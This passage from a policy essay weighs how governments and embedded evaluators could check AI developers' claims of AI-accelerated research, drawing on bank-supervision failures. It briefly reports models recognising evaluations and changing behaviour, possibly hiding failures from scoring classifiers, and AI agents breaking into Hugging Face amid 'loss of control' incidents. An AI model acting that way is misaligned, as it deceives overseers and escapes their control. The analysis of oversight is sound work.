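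Unlike a loan, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and Chan and colleagues report that leading models increasingly notice when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. If a model behaved well only during tests, handing research over to it would look less risky than it is. If it hid its failures from the classifier that scored its tasks, developers' figures for successful tasks would be too high.

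### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

A bank short of capital had a reason to understate its risk, but AI developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate how far AI speeds up their research. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results voluntarily, for marketing and recruitment, and to leave out weak ones. Evidence that AI works better with human help could hurt sales of AI agents. But evidence that AI does better alone could alarm the public about unemployment or loss of control. A company near one of its own safety thresholds also has a reason to report a speed-up just below it.

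A fixed margin for error, like the Basel Committee's multiplier of three, therefore suits developers' speed-up figures less well. Raising every reported speed-up by half would protect a regulator from a developer that understated its figure, but it would further inflate the figure of a developer that exaggerated to attract investors.

Comparing what a company tells different audiences may be more useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic also wrote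 privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But the public could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

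## Giving governments access to AI developers' evidence and the power to act on it

METR could compare Anthropic's public and private figures because Anthropic let it. A government that wants to do the same needs a right to the evidence, staff who can redo the calculation, and a way to make the company change course if the result is alarming. By December 2026 the European Union had many of these powers on paper. Three American states had passed narrower laws, and the White House had an agreement that companies could ignore without penalty. None of these measures was designed to track how much AI speeds up research inside a company.

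### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets it test the model itself or appoint outside experts to test it, and it can ask for the source code. Article 93 lets it request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

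The Commission sent its first requests in late August. One set asked about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in the Act, companies need not answer simple requests. For general-purpose models, though, the Act allows fines for not answering, so ignoring the letters would still have been risky.

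By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies and could draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It is also building secure test environments so it does not have to rely on providers' own results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

No court has decided whether these powers reach models that a company uses only for its own research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that this may exempt the unreleased models behind the summer's hacking incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

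The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of serious risk, so the Commission could test a released model for that ability. But if a company sells one model and keeps a stronger one that triples the pace of its own researchers' work, tests of the released model will not reveal the speedup. Even a test of the stronger model would measure only its abilities, and the pace of research also depends on the company's computing power and how its staff use the model.

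### The American states

California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using the models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these internal-use risks, normally every three months.

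This law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The law covers faster research only as a step towards such an incident, so a company could assess its models as unlikely to escape and never mention that those models had doubled the pace of its research. The state receives the summary without the records behind it, and cannot order the company to stop using a model. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

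The attorney general can also use other laws. In mid-November Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, whose AI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, but the state must first have grounds to sue.

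New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. That department absorbed the insurance department that Eric Dinallo ran during the AIG crisis, so the new office will have colleagues who know how to examine a firm. The office itself, though, will mainly rely on reports and penalties.

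Illinois's law comes closest to covering research. According to Huxiu's commentary, it applies from the development of a model, although the main duties to publish information begin at deployment, and it requires risk assessments of internal use and an outside audit every year. An audit gives the state information about the company that it could not get from summaries. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own written framework will not object to acceleration if the framework sets no limit on it. At METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration, nearly two years of progress at the old pace would also occur between annual audits.

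California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Another California bill, SB 813, would have the state approve private bodies to certify developers. These bills could produce better-qualified auditors and certifiers, but neither would put government examiners inside AI companies.

### The federal accord, and ways to leave

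On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text includes independent evaluation as one of four measures but does not specify how to conduct it, as The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it does not give any agency access to a company's records.

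The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI companies and can compel documents. Its remit is unfair competition and unfair or deceptive business practices, so it might pursue a company that published a false speed-up figure, but it has less basis for acting against one that published a true figure and continued development.

| | Does it see raw data? | Can it rerun the measure? | Does its remit reach the risk? | Can it order a change? | Can the firm leave? |
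|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTS and AIG | Could inspect | Never valued the swaps | Disputed | Probably, but never tried | By giving up its savings bank |
| SEC and Bear Stearns | Regular reports and meetings | Not routinely | Yes | Could set conditions | Yes |
| European Commission | Can demand documents | Can test models, not a company's speed-up | Uncertain for internal models | Yes, backed by fines | Only by leaving the EU market |
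| US state laws | Mostly summaries and reports, with an audit in Illinois | No state does so itself | Mainly through catastrophic risk | Mostly penalties | Not easily |
| White House accord | No | No | Left open | No | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, widely | Yes | Yes | No | Anthropic can end the access |

Companies can also try to replace the rules. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law. The advocate Nathan Calvin complained that it also seemed to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block an AI system. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger than the rival Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, and was not sure it was better than no law. A single federal rule could spare companies from conflicting demands, as AIG's savings bank charter spared it from having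 to form a new holding company in Europe. But the AIG case also illustrates the risk of replacing regulators with one that has a narrower remit.

### Redoing a developer's calculation

A regulator could check, with fairly little work, Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of its research that Claude "leads". It could draw 400 tasks at random from the company's records and have its own staff rate them. If the true share were 26%, the sample would come within about four percentage points of it 19 times out of 20. At half an hour per task, the work would take one person five weeks. The regulator would still have to settle what "leads" means, and the company's definition could change the result by more than the sampling error.

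The regulator would have to draw the sample itself, from the full log, because the data a developer supplies may have gaps. When the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI, they planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

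### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper argues that some of the worst dangers arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, so a test of the finished product comes too late. This argument also applies to research acceleration, since nearly all of it happens before a product exists.

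Anthropic announced the first arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

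The terms were looser for the assessment of research acceleration that METR published three weeks later. METR explained that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. Anthropic removed so much of the evidence that readers could see METR's number but could not follow how METR had reached it. METR kept the right to publish its conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected them. The terms may have differed because work on the assessment had begun before the October announcement.

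UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that those who work inside a lab should have no other significant business with it.

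OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with staff interviews that OpenAI controls |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitors | Access that the two must agree |
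| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with nothing published on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four has the job of measuring how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research. OpenAI's claim that its agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday therefore still has no outside check of the kind METR made at Anthropic.

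*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its team and decides on requests for more access. Transluce's full findings, including those on unreleased models, go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that Apollo can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. He welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's promise.

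Sydney Von Arx, who runs the research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work yet existed, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they could ask to speak to people it had not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Internal messages matter here because Anthropic's own index drew on Slack. Without access to them, an evaluator would have to rely on the figures the company had chosen to compile.

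Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's account in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. California's law protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company, but that list does not include private evaluators.

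### How good the comparison with bank examiners is

The Federal Reserve and the OCC keep teams of examiners inside the largest American banks. Anthropic is giving independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks, but Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks this compares poorly with bank supervision because six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Another practitioner, John Strand, welcomed the arrangement as exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Both commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

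A team of six is small, but it is twice the size of the SEC's team at Bear Stearns, which found many problems. The SEC failed to make the firm act on them, and METR has no power to make AI developers act.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) puts more weight on this. Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. The objection about authority is stronger. Personal ties are a reason to discount METR's favourable findings, but METR also published its estimate of a near-doubling, which was not favourable.

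Banks also work under guidance on their own models that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. The regulators asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. METR has the competence, but its incentives are mixed because it depends on companies for access. Its influence comes from publicity, which can embarrass a company but cannot force it to act.

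Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes another approach, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims that developers make. This gives evaluators something definite to test, as backtesting did with VaR. But if the developer picks the claims, evaluators may spend months on the wrong one. For example, AIG's claim that its swaps would almost never suffer credit losses had not been disproved when the company ran out of cash.

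### Capture, secrecy and false alarms

Evaluators who need developers to invite them back have a reason to soften their criticism. METR and Redwood admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders influenced their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings and said OpenAI's edits had removed nothing else important.

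Making the evaluators public officials would not solve this. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, why its examiners had missed so much before the crisis. He found that they deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up. Examiners had legal powers and secure jobs, but still came to share the banks' point of view. Rotating staff between companies helps, and so does having a separate team review the examiners' conclusions.

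AI companies have a real interest in secrecy. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the measures discussed in talks over evaluators' access included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at two labs at once. The second measure would make leaks less likely, but it would also prevent the kind of comparison between firms that exposed the German banks, unless a public body could combine the evaluators' results.

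A public body would probably tell outsiders less than METR does. American bank examiners' findings are confidential by law, and AIG's investors could not read the OTS's letters to its board. But a regulator could take the full records in confidence and still publish its central estimate and range, which would have stopped Anthropic from reporting a figure of almost two as simply below two. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants evaluators to give it time to fix problems before they publish. That delay is sensible for a security hole, but an estimate of research speed gives the developer nothing to fix and, in a fast-moving company, would be out of date by the time it was published.

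Acting on a wrong estimate could do harm. Suppose METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 covers 95% of the likely error, and a regulator steps in whenever the estimate reaches two. A company whose true speed-up is 1.6 would face a false alarm about 15% of the time. With four such companies, the chance of at least one false alarm is close to half. The regulator would also miss a company whose true speed-up is 2.5 about 15% of the time.

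The regulator could wait for two separate estimates above 2 before acting. False alarms at 1.6 would fall to about 2%, but the regulator would miss the company at 2.5 about 27% of the time. The gain also depends on the two estimates having different errors. If both use the company's own benchmarks, the second adds little, just as AIG's auditors and the rating agencies added little to AIG's model of the swaps.

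It would be better to require less evidence for the first step. An acceleration estimate above two could oblige a company to hand over more data and let the regulator test its best internal model, while an order to stop an activity would need stronger evidence. Bank examiners also had a series of increasingly strong measures, but they tended to keep using the mildest. Setting a deadline for each step would make that harder, because the regulator would have to explain in writing why it had not moved to the next one.

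### Limits that ignore the developer's own figure

The leverage ratio worked partly because a bank could not change it by changing its risk model. Limits on AI research could similarly be based on quantities that outsiders can check.

Computing power is the obvious candidate, because electricity use, chip purchases and cloud bills leave records with other companies. The laws already use it to decide which developers have extra duties, at 10^25 operations for the EU's strictest duties and 10^26 in California, but they don't limit how much a developer can use. Suppose a regulator capped the computing power a company could use for research, and better methods halved the amount needed for a given result every year. After two years the same cap would allow four times as much progress as at the start. If AI doubled the pace at which researchers found better methods, the cap would allow sixteen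 times as much, so it would loosen fastest when AI was speeding up research, which is the case it was meant for.

Companies would also look for uses of computing power that the cap did not count, just as banks moved mortgage securities off their balance sheets. California's law closes one such gap by counting the computing power used to retrain a model as well as to train it. It is harder to separate research from customer service, because a company that serves millions of customers needs huge data centres, and an outsider cannot tell from an electricity bill whether they are answering customers' questions or running research agents' experiments.

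A regulator could instead tie the number of people overseeing AI agents to how much the agents do. The EU code already asks companies to give those responsible for risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026), but "appropriate" does not specify how many staff.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and its agents work 3.1 hours for every human hour, or 24,800 hours over an eight-hour day. If a rule requires people to check one agent hour in twenty, and a reviewer can check ten agent hours in one hour, the company needs about 16 full-time reviewers. If agent hours double, it needs 31, whether or not it believes its research has sped up. But the company decides how to count an agent hour, and reviewers may approve whatever they see. They may also hand the reading to AI, as METR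 and Redwood had to for much of the Hugging Face material. One of the investigators admitted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the AI agents they used often missed key details or were overconfident.

Fixed pauses for review require no measurement of acceleration. If a company had to stop AI-run research for two weeks in every thirteen, it would lose about 15% of its research time, and a speed-up of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. In practice the loss would be smaller, because staff would plan experiments during the pause and run them all at once afterwards. A rival in a country without the rule would lose no time. Fixed dates also wouldn't reflect how much has changed since the last review, so it would make more sense to require a pause before a company uses each stronger model for its own research.

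Someone would also need the power to extend the pause. A review that ended on a set date, whatever the reviewers had found, would repeat what happened at Bear Stearns, where the SEC gave its approval before the inspection was finished.
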